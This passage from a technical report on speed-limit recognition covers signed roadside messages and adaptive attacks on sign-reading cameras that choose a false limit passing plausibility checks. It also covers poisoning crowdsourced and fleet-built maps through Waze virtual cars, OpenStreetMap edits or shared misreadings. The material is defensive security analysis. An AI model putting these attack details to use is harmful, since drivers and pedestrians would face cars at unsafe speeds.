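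The car gets the public key from a certificate, a signed statement from an authority it trusts. The certificate also lists what its holder may send, so a thief who extracts the private key from a bus shouldn't be able to use it to send speed limits that cars accept. A roadside unit that transmits signs for a second operator needs a separate certificate for that operator, according to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium.

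The EU's Joint Research Centre manages the European certificate system, according to the European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026), but not every cooperative service uses it. EU law now defines these services by their "secured and trusted messages", and some countries concluded that their services no longer qualified.

A valid signature proves that the message came from the holder of an authorized key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the limit is right. If an operator enters 120 instead of 80, the car receives the wrong limit with a valid signature.

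If someone steals a key, authorities can add its certificate to a published revocation list, but this protects only cars that have received the updated list. Authorities can also issue short-lived certificates and refuse to renew the one for the stolen key. If a certificate lasts 30 days and the theft occurs at a random time, the thief can use it for another 15 days on average.

Misbehavior detection looks for false messages from senders whose certificates are still valid. A car can check whether the country uses the speed limit in the message, whether the zone is near the transmitter and whether the car's camera reads the same number. It can report a mismatch to an authority, which may revoke the sender's certificate. But if many cars report that a message gives a limit of 50 while their cameras read 80, the message may be wrong or someone may have altered the sign. The authority would have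 to look at the sign or check the operator's records to find out which.

### Roads and cars equipped by 2026

Using C-Roads figures from January 2026, the European Commission counted about 5,900 roadside units in the EU, 3,900 of them on the trans-European network, the EU's main long-distance roads. Cooperative services covered 32,700 km of these roads, including 12,000 km covered only by mobile network. Böhm had reported about 3,000 units two months earlier. Construction is unlikely to explain the difference, so the two counts probably use different definitions or dates.

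Short-range reception on covered roads has gaps. If each of the 3,900 units reaches 800 meters in both directions, they cover about 6,200 km of road, or 30 percent of the 20,700 km that don't rely on the mobile network alone. In the gaps, the car has to keep the last message in memory.

Böhm puts the number of equipped vehicles at 2.5 million, about 1 percent of the roughly 250 million cars in the EU. Most are Volkswagens. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, reported in *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025) that 2.3 million vehicles with the technology had left the factories. The driver has to switch the function on, so fewer cars receive messages than are equipped to. At an industry event in April 2026 covered by Traffic Technology Today, one speaker said nobody would be interested in the newer 5G version without a real business case.

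In the United States, the industry association 5GAA (2026) lists the first "Day One Deployment District" for the current radio technology among the achievements of 2025, which suggests that coordinated deployment there has just begun.

C-Roads members have deployed in-vehicle speed limits among other services, according to the EU agency CINEA, but production cars do not appear to use them to determine the limit. Volkswagen describes using radio messages for hazard warnings and for cruise control that slows for a queue the driver cannot see yet, but does not mention speed limits. The sign display in its Arteon model uses data from the camera, the infotainment system and the vehicle, according to Wheelsjoint. Volvo Cars mentions signs the car has passed and map data, and van der Laan and colleagues name cameras and maps as the two inputs for ISA. Carmakers may still use broadcast limits without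 advertising it, since under their specification each manufacturer decides whether and how to use a message.

Euro NCAP's 2026 rating gives manufacturers a reason to install the radio, but Böhm lists the radio under local hazard warnings. Euro NCAP will discuss further uses of the radio for its 2029 protocol.

### Electronic signs and roadworks

Radio helps most where the limit changes too quickly for a map, as it does on electronic signs. For now, suppliers help the camera find these signs, as HERE does by storing the locations of variable signs in its speed-limit map.

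The data for a better solution often exist already. NDW's *Beeldstanden*, a Dutch data service, publishes what about 17,000 electronic signs are showing in real time, using data from the road operator's own systems. ISO (2023) specifies another format, TPEG-SPI, for sending drivers variable limits, roadworks limits and recent changes not yet on maps. On the Czech D3, a digitally signed message from the control center could confirm a camera reading of 150 km/h.

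At roadworks, where the map is often outdated and the camera may miss the new sign, a transmitter on a trailer could send the speed limit to the car even in rain or fog. Volkswagen reports that Germany's motorway company has fitted more than 1,000 roadworks trailers with radio transmitters, though Volkswagen mentions warnings rather than speed limits.

A message can also settle a disagreement between the camera and the map. In the earlier example, a camera reading of 80 against a map limit of 50 gave odds of 5.2 to 1 in favor of 80. Suppose the car also receives a message giving the limit as 50, and such a message would appear in only one of 1,000 cases where the real limit is 80. The odds are then about 190 to 1 in favor of 50. This calculation is valid only if the message and the map do not share a source.

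### New errors that radio can cause

An operator can switch off a sign while cars still hold its message. Under the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's requirements, the roadside unit then broadcasts a cancellation for five minutes and stops. Suppose a driver passes an electronic sign showing 80, then parks at a service area for 20 minutes with the car switched off. If the operator lifts the limit during the break, the car can miss the cancellation and may return to 80 when the driver sets off again.

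An expiry time would solve this but can cause the opposite error. If the operator sets it a few minutes ahead and keeps renewing it, a car that has left radio range misses the renewals and drops a limit that still applies, which the consortium warns could be critical. A car in a queue moving at 10 km/h covers only 1.7 km in ten minutes, so it could still be under the limit when a ten-minute message expires. The message in the Flemish example is valid for ten minutes, but Mobilidata sends its messages over the mobile network, so cars can get renewals wherever they have coverage.

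A faulty roadside unit must not transmit any sign messages, which is safer than sending wrong ones. But a car that receives nothing cannot tell whether there is no special limit, the unit has failed or someone is jamming the signal.

The operator may also draw the zone wrongly. If the zone ends 500 meters too early, a car at 120 km/h treats the limit as over for the last 15 seconds, and cruise control may speed the car up. Even a zone that meets the requirements can leave it unclear which road it covers. On a bend, the requirements allow the straight line between two points to lie up to 10 meters from the true center of the lanes. If a service road runs 15 meters from the motorway, the line could be 5 meters from the service road and 10 meters from the motorway it describes.

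An attacker who takes over an operator's control center is more dangerous than one who alters signs with tape. The first could send false limits with valid digital signatures to every car in the region and change the electronic signs to match, so the camera would confirm the message. A car can limit the damage by accepting any message that lowers the limit but accepting an increase only if the map allows it. This rule would rarely reject a genuine message, because electronic signs mostly show limits at or below the road's normal maximum. It would, however, reject a genuine higher limit on the D3 if the map listed only 130 km/h.

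An error in a shared database can make both the map and the message wrong. Mobilidata's *Static and dynamic speed limits* explains that the program generates messages for 30 km/h zones from the official TN-ITS feed, the same kind of feed that supplies map makers. If the feed is missing a new 30 km/h zone, the map may show 50 km/h and no message will correct it. If the feed has the wrong hours for a school zone, the map and the message may both contradict a correct camera reading. A car that used a majority vote would then choose the wrong limit.

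### Machine-readable marks on signs

A sign could also carry a printed code for the camera, perhaps in a material visible only in infrared. Tape over the middle of a 3 would not change the code, so the car would detect that the number and the code do not match.

A simple code for the value would be easy to forge. Adding a digital signature would make forgery much harder, and if the signature covered the sign's position, a copy would not work elsewhere. However, a signed code needs more space. A common type of signature takes up 64 bytes, and the value, position and sign number might need another 20. A QR code with medium error correction needs a grid of 37 by 37 squares to hold these 84 bytes. If the code is 60 cm wide, each square is 1.6 cm wide. With a camera focal length of 1,600 pixels, as in the earlier size example, each square would appear at least two pixels wide only within 13 meters,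 a distance that a car at 100 km/h covers in less than half a second.

The European Commission's ISA regulation would allow such codes as a supplement. It lets cars recognize signs through "direct visual observation of road signs or other effective methods", without naming those methods. However, the approval test uses each country's existing signs, so a car that could read only the codes would fail. The codes would also have the same weaknesses as camera readings of the number, since mud can cover both the number and the code.

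### Limits reported by other cars

Under the same regulation, cars may also use real-time information from other vehicles in place of a camera reading, and other cars may drive the approval-test route to supply it. The manufacturer must specify the conditions in detail, and the laboratory and the authority must agree that they are workable and reflect real use. Van der Laan and colleagues consider the rules on roadworks limits sent by radio not clearly enough defined.

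A product sheet from HERE (2018) describes an early system of this kind. Each car sent the type and value of a sign, along with the time and the car's position and heading. The service changed a speed limit after receiving three such messages within 24 hours.

The time needed to collect three reports of a sign depends on traffic. If 1 percent of vehicles send reports, a motorway with 50,000 vehicles a day in one direction produces three reports in about nine minutes. On a country road with 100 vehicles a day, the chance of getting three reports in 24 hours is only about 8 percent, even if every reporting car reads the sign correctly. Short-lived roadworks there could end before any other car received the speed limit.

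## Attacks designed to pass the checks

Every check accepts some wrong readings, and an attacker who knows the checks can aim for one of those readings. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack. A road-class rule would have rejected McAfee's 85 mph reading on an ordinary road, but an adaptive attacker would choose a speed that the rule allows.

### The most harmful reading that still passes

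The attacker faces a constrained choice. If s is the real limit, r the false reading and H the harm it causes, the attacker wants to

maximize H(r, s) subject to c₁(r) = c₂(r) = … = 1

Here c_i(r) is 1 if check i accepts the reading r and 0 if not. For readings that are too high, a rough measure of the harm H is kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, so H = (r / s)².

Take an invented street with a limit of 30 km/h, in a country whose signs show 20, 30, 50, 70, 90, 110 or 130. Each row of the table adds one check to those above it:

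| Check added | Highest reading accepted | Kinetic energy compared with 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | 130 km/h | 18.8 times |
| Road class (at most 70 in towns) | 70 km/h | 5.4 times |
| Jump rule (at most 20 km/h higher) | 50 km/h | 2.8 times |
| Correct map limit, no reading above it | 30 km/h | No increase |

The rules remove most of the possible harm, but a 30 limit misread as 50 passes all three, which is still a serious error on a street with pedestrians.

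The table overstates the benefit of rejecting extreme values on short streets. A car that accelerates at 1.5 meters per second squared needs about 40 meters to get from 30 to 50 km/h. In 100 meters, it gets from 30 to only 69 km/h, whether its target is 70 or 130 km/h. A driver is also more likely to notice the car accelerating toward 130 km/h than toward 70.

A dangerously wrong speed limit can pass a check against a list of valid values, as tests of a Mobileye camera show. Nassi and colleagues projected 21 different speed-limit signs, including impossible ones such as 43 and 200. The camera ignored 15 of them and displayed an ordinary limit for the rest, such as 80 for a projected 88, as if it had a list of valid limits. But when the team projected a sign from a drone in a city street with a limit of 30 km/h, the camera displayed 90. A car travelling at 90 km/h has nine times the kinetic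 energy it has at 30 km/h.

An attacker who alters several signs in a row can also get past a jump rule by changing the limit in steps, because the car compares each reading with the last one it accepted. With a 20 km/h threshold, two false signs can raise the limit from 30 to 70 km/h. The road-class rule and the map check don't have this weakness, since neither depends on the previous sign.

### Where the checks are weakest

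The attacker can also choose where to attack. If a map is right on 95 percent of roads, it can expose a false high reading at 95 percent of randomly chosen signs, but it does not protect against an attacker who picks a sign from the other 5 percent. The map still helps by making most signs useless to the attacker.

Attacks are simplest on roads without a stored limit, because the car has only the plausibility rules to check the reading against. On such roads, a manufacturer can make cruise control wait for the driver to confirm any increase.

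An outdated map can be worse than no map. When Wales lowered its default speed limit from 30 mph to 20, old maps still listed 30 for thousands of miles of affected streets. If someone altered a 20 sign on one of those streets to read as 30, the map would confirm the false reading.

At roadworks, the car has to rely on the camera for limits that the map lacks. Suppose a crew puts up a 60 km/h sign on a motorway where the map has 120. If an attacker makes the sign read as 100, the reading is still below the map limit, so even a car that always takes the lower value accepts it. The car's kinetic energy at 100 km/h is again 2.8 times what it would be at 60, this time beside people working on the road. A signed radio message from the roadworks trailer would give the car the correct limit even if the camera misread the sign.

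Some stretches of road suit an attack because the map shows a change in the speed limit there. For example, the limit may rise from 50 to 80 km/h at the edge of a village. If the software allows for a map error of 100 meters, it will accept a false 80 sign up to 100 meters inside the village. The tolerance limits the effect to those 100 meters, which take about seven seconds to drive at 50 km/h and less if the car speeds up.

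### Tests against context checks

Researchers have tested adaptive attacks on several kinds of consistency check, though mostly with objects other than speed-limit signs. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) attacks a defense called SCEME, which learns how objects in a scene normally relate to one another. SCEME might flag, for example, a speed-limit sign at an intersection where a stop sign would be normal.

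SCEME describes each object's relation to its surroundings as a list of numbers. For each category of object, a small neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the lists found in normal images. If the network reconstructs a new list badly, SCEME raises an alarm. The team set the alarm threshold so that 10 percent of unaltered images triggered it, which would be far too many for a car. A manufacturer would have to relax the threshold, which would let more attacks pass.

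An attack had to fool the object detector and also avoid the alarm. The table multiplies the two success rates for one collection of photographs:

| Attacker's goal | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack, whole image | Adaptive attack, target object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify an object | 19% | 80% | 59% |
| Hide an object | 30% | 86% | 79% |
| Invent an object | 39% | 66% | 33% |

The last column is the most relevant to a sticker, which can change the sign but not the street around it. On a second collection, with more objects per image, the adaptive attack on the whole image succeeded 57 to 73 percent of the time. Success tended to fall as the number of objects rose, probably because the attack had to keep more of them consistent.

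All of these attacks changed digital images directly. None used printed stickers, which would have to work at different distances and in different light, so success rates on a road would probably be lower. But a speed-limit attack may not need to defeat the context check. A 50 sign looks as natural as a 30 sign on the same street, so SCEME would be unlikely to flag the false number.

### Tests against object tracking

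Tracking should make attacks harder, because one bad frame is not enough to create or delete an object. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) used a common configuration for video at 30 frames per second, in which the tracker starts following an object after six frames and forgets it after 60 frames without a match. To make an object disappear, an ordinary attack has to fool the detector in about 60 frames in a row, which requires a success rate above 98 percent, far higher than that of any attack the team knew of.

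The adaptive attack exploited the tracker's prediction of where the object would go next. Besides erasing the object, it made the detector report it slightly to one side, so the tracker estimated a false movement. When the detections returned to normal, the tracker no longer linked them to the old track. Nearly all attempts succeeded with three manipulated frames, compared with at most 25 percent for the ordinary attack. The false track could then last for two seconds, while the tracker took 0.2 seconds to start following the real object again.

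Jia and colleagues used 20 hand-picked video clips of vehicles and changed the images digitally. The results don't carry over directly to signs. Three of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a speed limit in memory for at least a minute after a brief view, so disrupting a track for two seconds might have no effect once the car has stored the sign. The attack also changes where an object seems to be, not the number on it. This might matter for a car that uses a sign's position to decide whether it belongs to an exit lane, but Jia and colleagues did not test that.

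An attacker who wants to change the number the car reads needs the same wrong reading in most frames. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed to produce this. It uses flickering LEDs to put stripes on the sign that appear in the camera image but are invisible to people. In the best result, the software assigned the sign to the wrong class in 94 percent of frames as the car passed, so a majority vote would almost certainly confirm the error.

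### PercepGuard and attackers who know about it

PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves in a way that fits its class, has had more thorough tests against adaptive attacks. Man and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew every detail of the system and wanted a car to be classified as a person. Detection fell as the attacker changed more of the image. In 416-by-416-pixel images, PercepGuard caught 98.7 percent of attacks that used 20-by-20-pixel patches and 85.7 percent of those that used 60-by-60-pixel patches. When the team simulated a projector that could change everything except the sky, it caught 42 percent.

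The team then added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. A person who stays directly in front of a car at 60 km/h is implausible, whatever shape the detector reports. In a driving simulator, this version caught 97 percent of the attacks with the large projector. With patches of 60 by 60 pixels, the result depended on which sensors the attacker also controlled:

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks detected |
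|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and wheel-speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

A second source therefore helps greatly as long as the attacker can't control it. When the attacker controls all three sources, the larger system does worse than the camera-only version, although the two figures come from different sets of videos. Man and colleagues attribute this to neural networks becoming more vulnerable to attack as their capacity grows.

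Another attack, described in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), aimed to mislead the car about where an object was going. It left the object's class alone and slightly shifted its box, a change that PercepGuard does not check closely. PercepGuard raised an alarm in 4 of 400 scenes.

### Natural-looking images that cars read as signs

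The strongest recent result on production cars comes from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (November 2025). The team used a text-to-image model to produce pictures that resemble logos or street art but that software reads as signs. They designed the images against one public detector and tested them outdoors on others. The average success rate across distances, angles, light conditions and two types of sign was 83.3 percent. The false 5 km/h sign worked in at least 96 percent of cases by day and by night, while the false stop sign's success rate fell from 85 percent in sunshine to 48 percent at night.

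The team then drove two production cars from different brands past the images on a sunny afternoon, with each image either in front of the car or to the side. An observer in the back seat watched the displays. The 97 percent success rate is impressive because the team had no access to the cars' software, but it covers only the 5 km/h and children-crossing signs.

A limit of 5 km/h is an easy target for cross-checks, and one that an adaptive attacker would avoid. The table compares it with a false 50 on a 30 km/h street, which the team did not test. It assumes a correct map and a jump rule with a threshold of 20 km/h:

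| Check | False 5 on a 50 km/h road | False 50 on a 30 km/h road |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | Depends on the country | Passes |
| Road class | Fails | Passes |
| Jump rule in both directions | Fails | Passes |
| Jump rule for increases only | Passes | Passes |
| Agreement across frames | Passes | Passes |
| Lower of camera and map | Passes | Fails |

The cars displayed 5 km/h, so either they had no rule against such a low value or their rules allowed it at the test site. The numerical checks don't apply to the children-crossing sign. A map that lists no school nearby would be weak evidence against it, because a warning sign can be new.

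An older experiment suggests that attacks using plausible speed limits can work too. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers altered the numbers in a printed lottery advertisement and attached it to a car. A Mobileye camera in the car behind read the numbers as a 30 km/h sign in one test and a 50 km/h sign in another. Both values would pass most plausibility rules in a town. But the advertisement was on a vehicle, so a check on size and motion could have rejected it. The same picture on a roadside billboard would be harder to reject.

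The 2025 team also tried existing defenses in the laboratory. Against three programs that search for suspicious patches, the attack still succeeded 83, 58 and 44 percent of the time. The most effective of the three also cut detection of real signs to 4 percent, which makes it useless in a car. ContraNet, which checks whether an image's meaning matches the features the classifier relied on, caught the images without text but missed some with text.

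### Attacks on the camera and the map together

No one appears to have published a study of attacks on a camera and a stored speed-limit map as one system. This is a serious gap, since most new European cars probably combine the two. Existing studies cover altered signs, spoofed positions and corrupted maps separately.

The closest attacks target a different kind of map, one of lane lines and road edges that some self-driving systems draw from their cameras while they drive. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) both describe attacks that corrupt this map, and both measure the effect on the planned route. The map comes from the same images as the camera's other readings, so it can't serve as an independent check on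 them. Neither study deals with speed limits.

In the preprint *The Fluorescent Veil*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) present a sign attack that uses fluorescent ink. They propose detailed maps as a defense, because signs rarely change and changes usually need official approval. They concede that cars would still need to sense signs, and they report no test of the idea.

*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) describes a defense that compares the current image of a sign with older Street View images of the same sign and takes a majority vote. A new sticker affects only the current image, so the older ones outvote it. The vote would probably also reject a genuine new limit until enough new images existed. Giving an old map priority over the camera has the same weakness.

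### Cost, knowledge and traces

Defenders reply that an attack on several checks costs more, requires more knowledge and leaves more evidence. The argument about cost is convincing where the attacker has to deceive a second sensor. Man and colleagues estimated that a display large enough for their biggest patch would cost about $40,000, and a projector about $13,000 for use at night or $375,000 by day. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attacks on a related defense needed image changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on tracking.

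Combining attacks also makes failure more likely. If an altered sign fools the camera half the time and a false satellite position independently defeats the map lookup one time in five, both succeed together only one time in ten. But the attacker doesn't need the second attack at a sign where the map is missing or outdated. Passing the plausibility rules may also take no extra effort, because the attacker only has to pick a number the rules accept.

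Evidence is mixed on how much attackers need to know about the target system. Wang and colleagues' patches mostly failed on production cars, which suggests that unfamiliar software is an obstacle, but the AI-generated images overcame it on two cars. In Yin and colleagues' tests, attackers who knew the defense's design but not its parameters or training data passed the context check about as often as those who knew everything. Brito, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, went further and assumed an attacker who never saw the target's output. Their attack still fooled the protected system more often than attacks that ignored context. An attacker can also rent a particular car and watch its display to learn how it resolves conflicts between camera and map.

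Physical attacks leave traces. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Outline of Deception* that an attacker has to place a patch beforehand, where road users can see it for a long time. Their own patches follow the edge of the sign to be less conspicuous. In the study of AI-generated images, only 21 percent of 121 participants thought the images contained a real sign, and 41 percent thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. Many drivers might therefore find the image odd but see no reason to report it. Light-based attacks leave nothing on the sign, but the equipment has to be nearby while they run.

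A car could also record disagreements between its camera and its map, which would help investigators find altered signs. But an attack that passes every check produces no disagreement to record. The remaining evidence would come from drivers who see 30 on the sign and brake when the car speeds up. Several such corrections at the same sign would strongly suggest that it had been altered, but the override figures that EU law requires are totals and don't show where the overrides happened.

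## Poisoning maps built from users and fleets

A false reading that passes every check in a car normally affects only the cars that drive past the sign. It can spread further if those cars send their readings to a map maker, who may then change the stored limit for everyone who uses the map. Putting false information into a map is called poisoning. An attacker can poison a map with an altered sign, simulated cars or, where anyone may edit the map, an ordinary user account.

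### How an observation changes the map

OpenStreetMap has the shortest process for changing a speed limit. Anyone with a free account can make the change, and it enters the public database without prior review. Another volunteer who notices an error can restore the earlier version. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, local volunteers should deal with vandalism first where possible. The project's Data Working Group can also block accounts, typically for up to 96 hours.

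Companies that use OpenStreetMap data copy it at their own intervals. In *Tesla NAV Speed Limit errors*, Larryd517 (2022) describes adding a 25 mph limit to local streets in OpenStreetMap because a Tesla assumed 35 there. The car still assumed 35 seven months later, so it probably didn't use OpenStreetMap for those streets. But a company that did would have received a limit set by a newcomer.

Waze collects positions from its users' phones to estimate traffic speeds, and users can report accidents or road closures. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) worked out how Waze handled these reports. It merged reports of the same type at the same place and removed an event after about 30 minutes, or sooner if two users in a row marked it as "not there". Waze's volunteer editors set speed limits, which have no such expiry.

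Fleet-built maps such as Mobileye's use what customers' cars observe while driving. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping Using a Dissimilarity Measure* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) describes a design from Renault and a French university. A car detects a sign, tracks it across video frames and compares its type and position with the onboard map. If they differ, the car reports a change, and the server sends every car that enters the area a "job request" to upload its detections. The server groups these by sign type and then by location. Once the new map reaches a required quality, the server sends it to all the cars and ends the request.

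The team simulated 5 to 50 cars on 1.2 km of urban road with 33 signs. Each car recognized the type of sign correctly 95 percent of the time and missed about 10 percent of signs. The F1 score, which penalizes both missing and invented signs, rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25. Beyond about 30 cars, adding more noticeably improved only the estimated positions of the signs.

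When a simulated car misread a sign, the software picked a wrong type at random for that car, so two cars rarely made the same mistake. On a real road, a strip of tape could cause every car to misread the sign in the same way.

### Simulated cars in Waze and a cart of phones

In their attacks on Waze, Wang and colleagues first ran the app on simulated phones and fed it false positions. On an empty road, one slow-moving virtual car made Waze display a traffic jam. The same method worked on 18 more roads in five US states and British Columbia. The team chose remote roads, mostly tested at night, and stopped if real users came near.

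When slow virtual cars and fast ones passed together, Waze gave extra weight to the larger group. The team inferred this formula:

S = (S_major × N_major + S_average × N_minor) / (N_major + N_minor)

N_major and N_minor are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, S_major is the speed of the larger group, and S_average is the average speed of all the cars. With three virtual cars at 10 mph and one real car at 30 mph, the average is 15 mph, but the formula gives 11.25 mph. An attacker whose virtual cars outnumber the real ones could therefore largely cancel the honest reports.

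The team also decoded the messages between the app and its server, which let them replace the simulated phones with short scripts. A single server could then run 1,000 virtual cars, which drove along a Texas highway at 15 mph in the middle of the night. The app showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept showing it for the rest of the hour-long test.

The proposed defense requires phones to prove that they have been near one another. The server gives one phone a random Wi-Fi network name to broadcast, and a second phone has to report the name it receives. In tests at highway speed, this worked 98 percent of the time at distances under 80 meters. Each success links the two phones. An algorithm called SybilRank then starts from a few trusted points, such as public Wi-Fi networks at known locations, and calculates how likely a short random walk along the links is to reach each device. Virtual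 cars can link freely to one another but need a real phone to link to real users, so they get low scores.

In a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 virtual cars, the algorithm ranked a random virtual car below a random real one more than 98 percent of the time when the attacker had one real phone. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to reduce that to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

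After the team contacted Google, Waze changed its app in April 2016 to send a user's position only while the user was driving and to hide the start and end of each trip. The team had also shown that users could be tracked, and these changes made that harder, but they did nothing to verify reports. The experiment is now a decade old, so it is weak evidence of how Waze would respond today.

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert produced a similar effect with real phones. He pulled 99 of them through Berlin in a cart, each with its own Google account and SIM card, and Google Maps displayed a traffic jam, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). Borrowing and renting the phones took more than a year of planning, though someone else later produced the effect with as few as 20. The same article reports Google's reply that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but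 had no method for wagons yet. The Wi-Fi test would not have helped, because the phones were real and close to other users, and the test cannot show that a phone is in a car.

Neither demonstration changed a stored speed limit. Google now takes limits from Street View photographs, according to Frank, so a false traffic jam would not directly affect those limits.

### Vandalism in OpenStreetMap

Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022), in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, collected more than 18,000 cases of vandalism from five years of the map's edit history. Vandals have deleted large parts of Munich and added an invented town in the ocean. *Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games* (2020) describes how players of Pokémon GO, which used the map, added false lakes and paths to gain an advantage in the game. It also cites an estimate that only 0.2 percent of edits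 are vandalism.

Volunteers usually repair vandalism in OpenStreetMap within minutes or hours, according to Geography Realm's *Efforts to Combat Map Vandalism in OpenStreetMap Data*, but those times cover only the vandalism that someone found. A false speed limit is much harder to notice than a missing city. In Wales, an outdated limit stayed in OpenStreetMap for at least a year.

Even a brief false edit can last if a company copies the map before the edit is removed. If an edit stays up for six hours and a navigation company copies the map once every 30 days, the chance that the copy includes the edit is 6/720, or 0.8 percent. If it does, the error stays in the company's map until the next copy a month later. An attacker who knows when the company copies the map can make the edit just before then. In August 2018, antisemitic vandalism in OpenStreetMap reached Snapchat's maps.

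Finding vandalism takes a lot of work. Neis (2017), in *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, examined roughly 1,200 suspicious sets of edits over several weeks and questioned 283 of them. Of those 283, 45 percent were related to vandalism, and only 20 of the people who made the edits replied.

A larger wave began in October 2023, when volunteers in Israel reported vandalism. *What happens when VGI is threatened?* (2025) traces how this led to a limit on edits. A post in *How about limit new accounts?* describes a week of effort by volunteers and a day of repairs. Some waves of vandalism removed the names of more than 400,000 objects, according to a post in *The new rate limiting prevents participants to Missing Maps mapathons from saving buildings*.

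OpenStreetMap responded by allowing new accounts only 1,000 edits per hour on their first day, with the limit rising over the first week. GIScience Blog's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* calculated that this would have affected 3,304 newcomers between January and October 2023, of whom the Data Working Group had blocked only 294. More than half of the affected newcomers were volunteers mapping for humanitarian projects. A limit of 5,000 edits per hour would have affected only 352 users and still stopped about half of the sets of edits. Neither limit would stop someone from changing the speed limit on one street, which takes a single edit.

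### When every camera misreads the same sign

An attacker may be able to poison a fleet-built map without an account or a simulated car. Suppose someone alters a 50 km/h sign so that one supplier's cameras read it as 80. Under the Renault design, the mismatch between the first car's reading and the map would trigger a job request, and every equipped car that passed would upload its own reading. If they all used the same camera software, they would all report 80, and the server would change the map. The next car would read 80 on the sign and find 80 in the map, so the cross-check would accept the wrong limit.

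To prevent mistakes, a map maker can require k matching reports before changing a limit. Suppose each car misreads a sign with probability p, always as the same wrong number, and the errors are independent. The chance that the first k cars all report the wrong number is then

P = p^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 3, this is 8 in a million. Now suppose that a share q of signs has a defect, such as glare from a fixed lamp or a strip of tape, that makes every car misread them. The chance becomes

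P = q + (1 − q) × p^k

The second term shrinks as k grows, but the first does not. The table uses p = 0.02 and q = 0.0001, or one sign in 10,000:

| Matching reports required | Independent errors only | With shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.01% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.0108% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 0.01% |

For the sign that someone has altered, q is effectively 1, so no value of k helps.

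Even if cars make errors independently, the map maker has to consider how many cars pass. If 100 cars each have a 2 percent chance of reporting the same wrong number, the chance that at least three do so is about 32 percent. HERE's early service, which changed a limit after three matching messages in 24 hours, could therefore have adopted wrong limits on busy roads unless it also considered the correct reports. Requiring a majority of all reports to agree solves this problem.

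But, as with voting across video frames, a majority rule makes an alteration more likely to succeed if it fools each car more than half the time. If each car in a fleet independently had a 58 percent chance of misreading the sign, the rate McAfee measured, the wrong number would win a majority among 100 cars about 94 percent of the time, and almost always among 1,000.

The error can also remain in the map after someone removes the tape from the sign. The cameras read 50 again, but each car's map still shows 80 until enough cars have reported the change and that car has received the update. With quarterly updates, a sign altered for two weeks could leave a false limit in some cars for three months. During that time, a car that gives the map priority would use the false limit instead of its camera's correct reading.

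None of the studies described here tested this sequence on a real fleet-built map, so it is unclear how easily it would work in practice. However, *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey of the field, warns of a security problem in which a group of vehicles sending false data could trigger a false update.

### Maps that a car draws as it drives

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* reports a weakness in the neural networks that map lane lines and road edges as the car drives. The networks tend to draw the left and right edges of a road with similar shapes, so at a fork where one edge turns away and the other continues straight, they may draw both as straight. The team attributes this partly to the training data, in which only about a fifth of scenes are asymmetric.

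An attacker can trigger the error by placing a bright flashlight or a printed patch beside the road, near the point where the edge starts to turn. The team tested this on 100 asymmetric scenes from a public driving dataset, using separate attacks to erase turns and to make them appear too early:

| Result | No attack | Flashlight | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the planned route unreachable | 27% | 44% | 44% |
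| Planned path crosses the real road edge | 10% | 27% | 21% |

The team also drove a test car through eight real scenes. The software missed the turn in one scene without interference, in all eight with the flashlight and in seven with the patch. Making a turn appear too early was harder, and succeeded three times with the flashlight and twice with the patch. A passing vehicle that briefly hid the turn could cause the same error without an attacker. Further training on asymmetric scenes lowered the share of unreachable routes by up to 11 percentage points, but the share of unsafe paths by only 3.

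Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *TwinIR* that a single light sometimes fails because another visible road edge may give the network enough information to reconstruct the turn. Their attack uses near-infrared light, which cameras detect but people barely see, and aims a second light at that edge when this helps. Compared with no attack, it raised the share of unreachable routes by 25 to 28 percentage points and the share of unsafe paths by 19 to 20.

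The false lines normally matter only while the car is near the light, but the 2025 team warns that a car could upload them to a shared map and mislead other cars. If the shared map lost an exit ramp, for example, a car on that ramp might match its position to the motorway and look up the motorway's speed limit instead of the ramp's.

### Defenses and their costs

Identity checks work against simulated cars. A carmaker can give each car a private key to sign its uploads, which is easier than verifying millions of phones, but it then has to manage the keys. The proximity test for phones creates a record of which users were near one another. Signatures don't protect against an altered traffic sign, because the misreadings come from real cars with valid keys.

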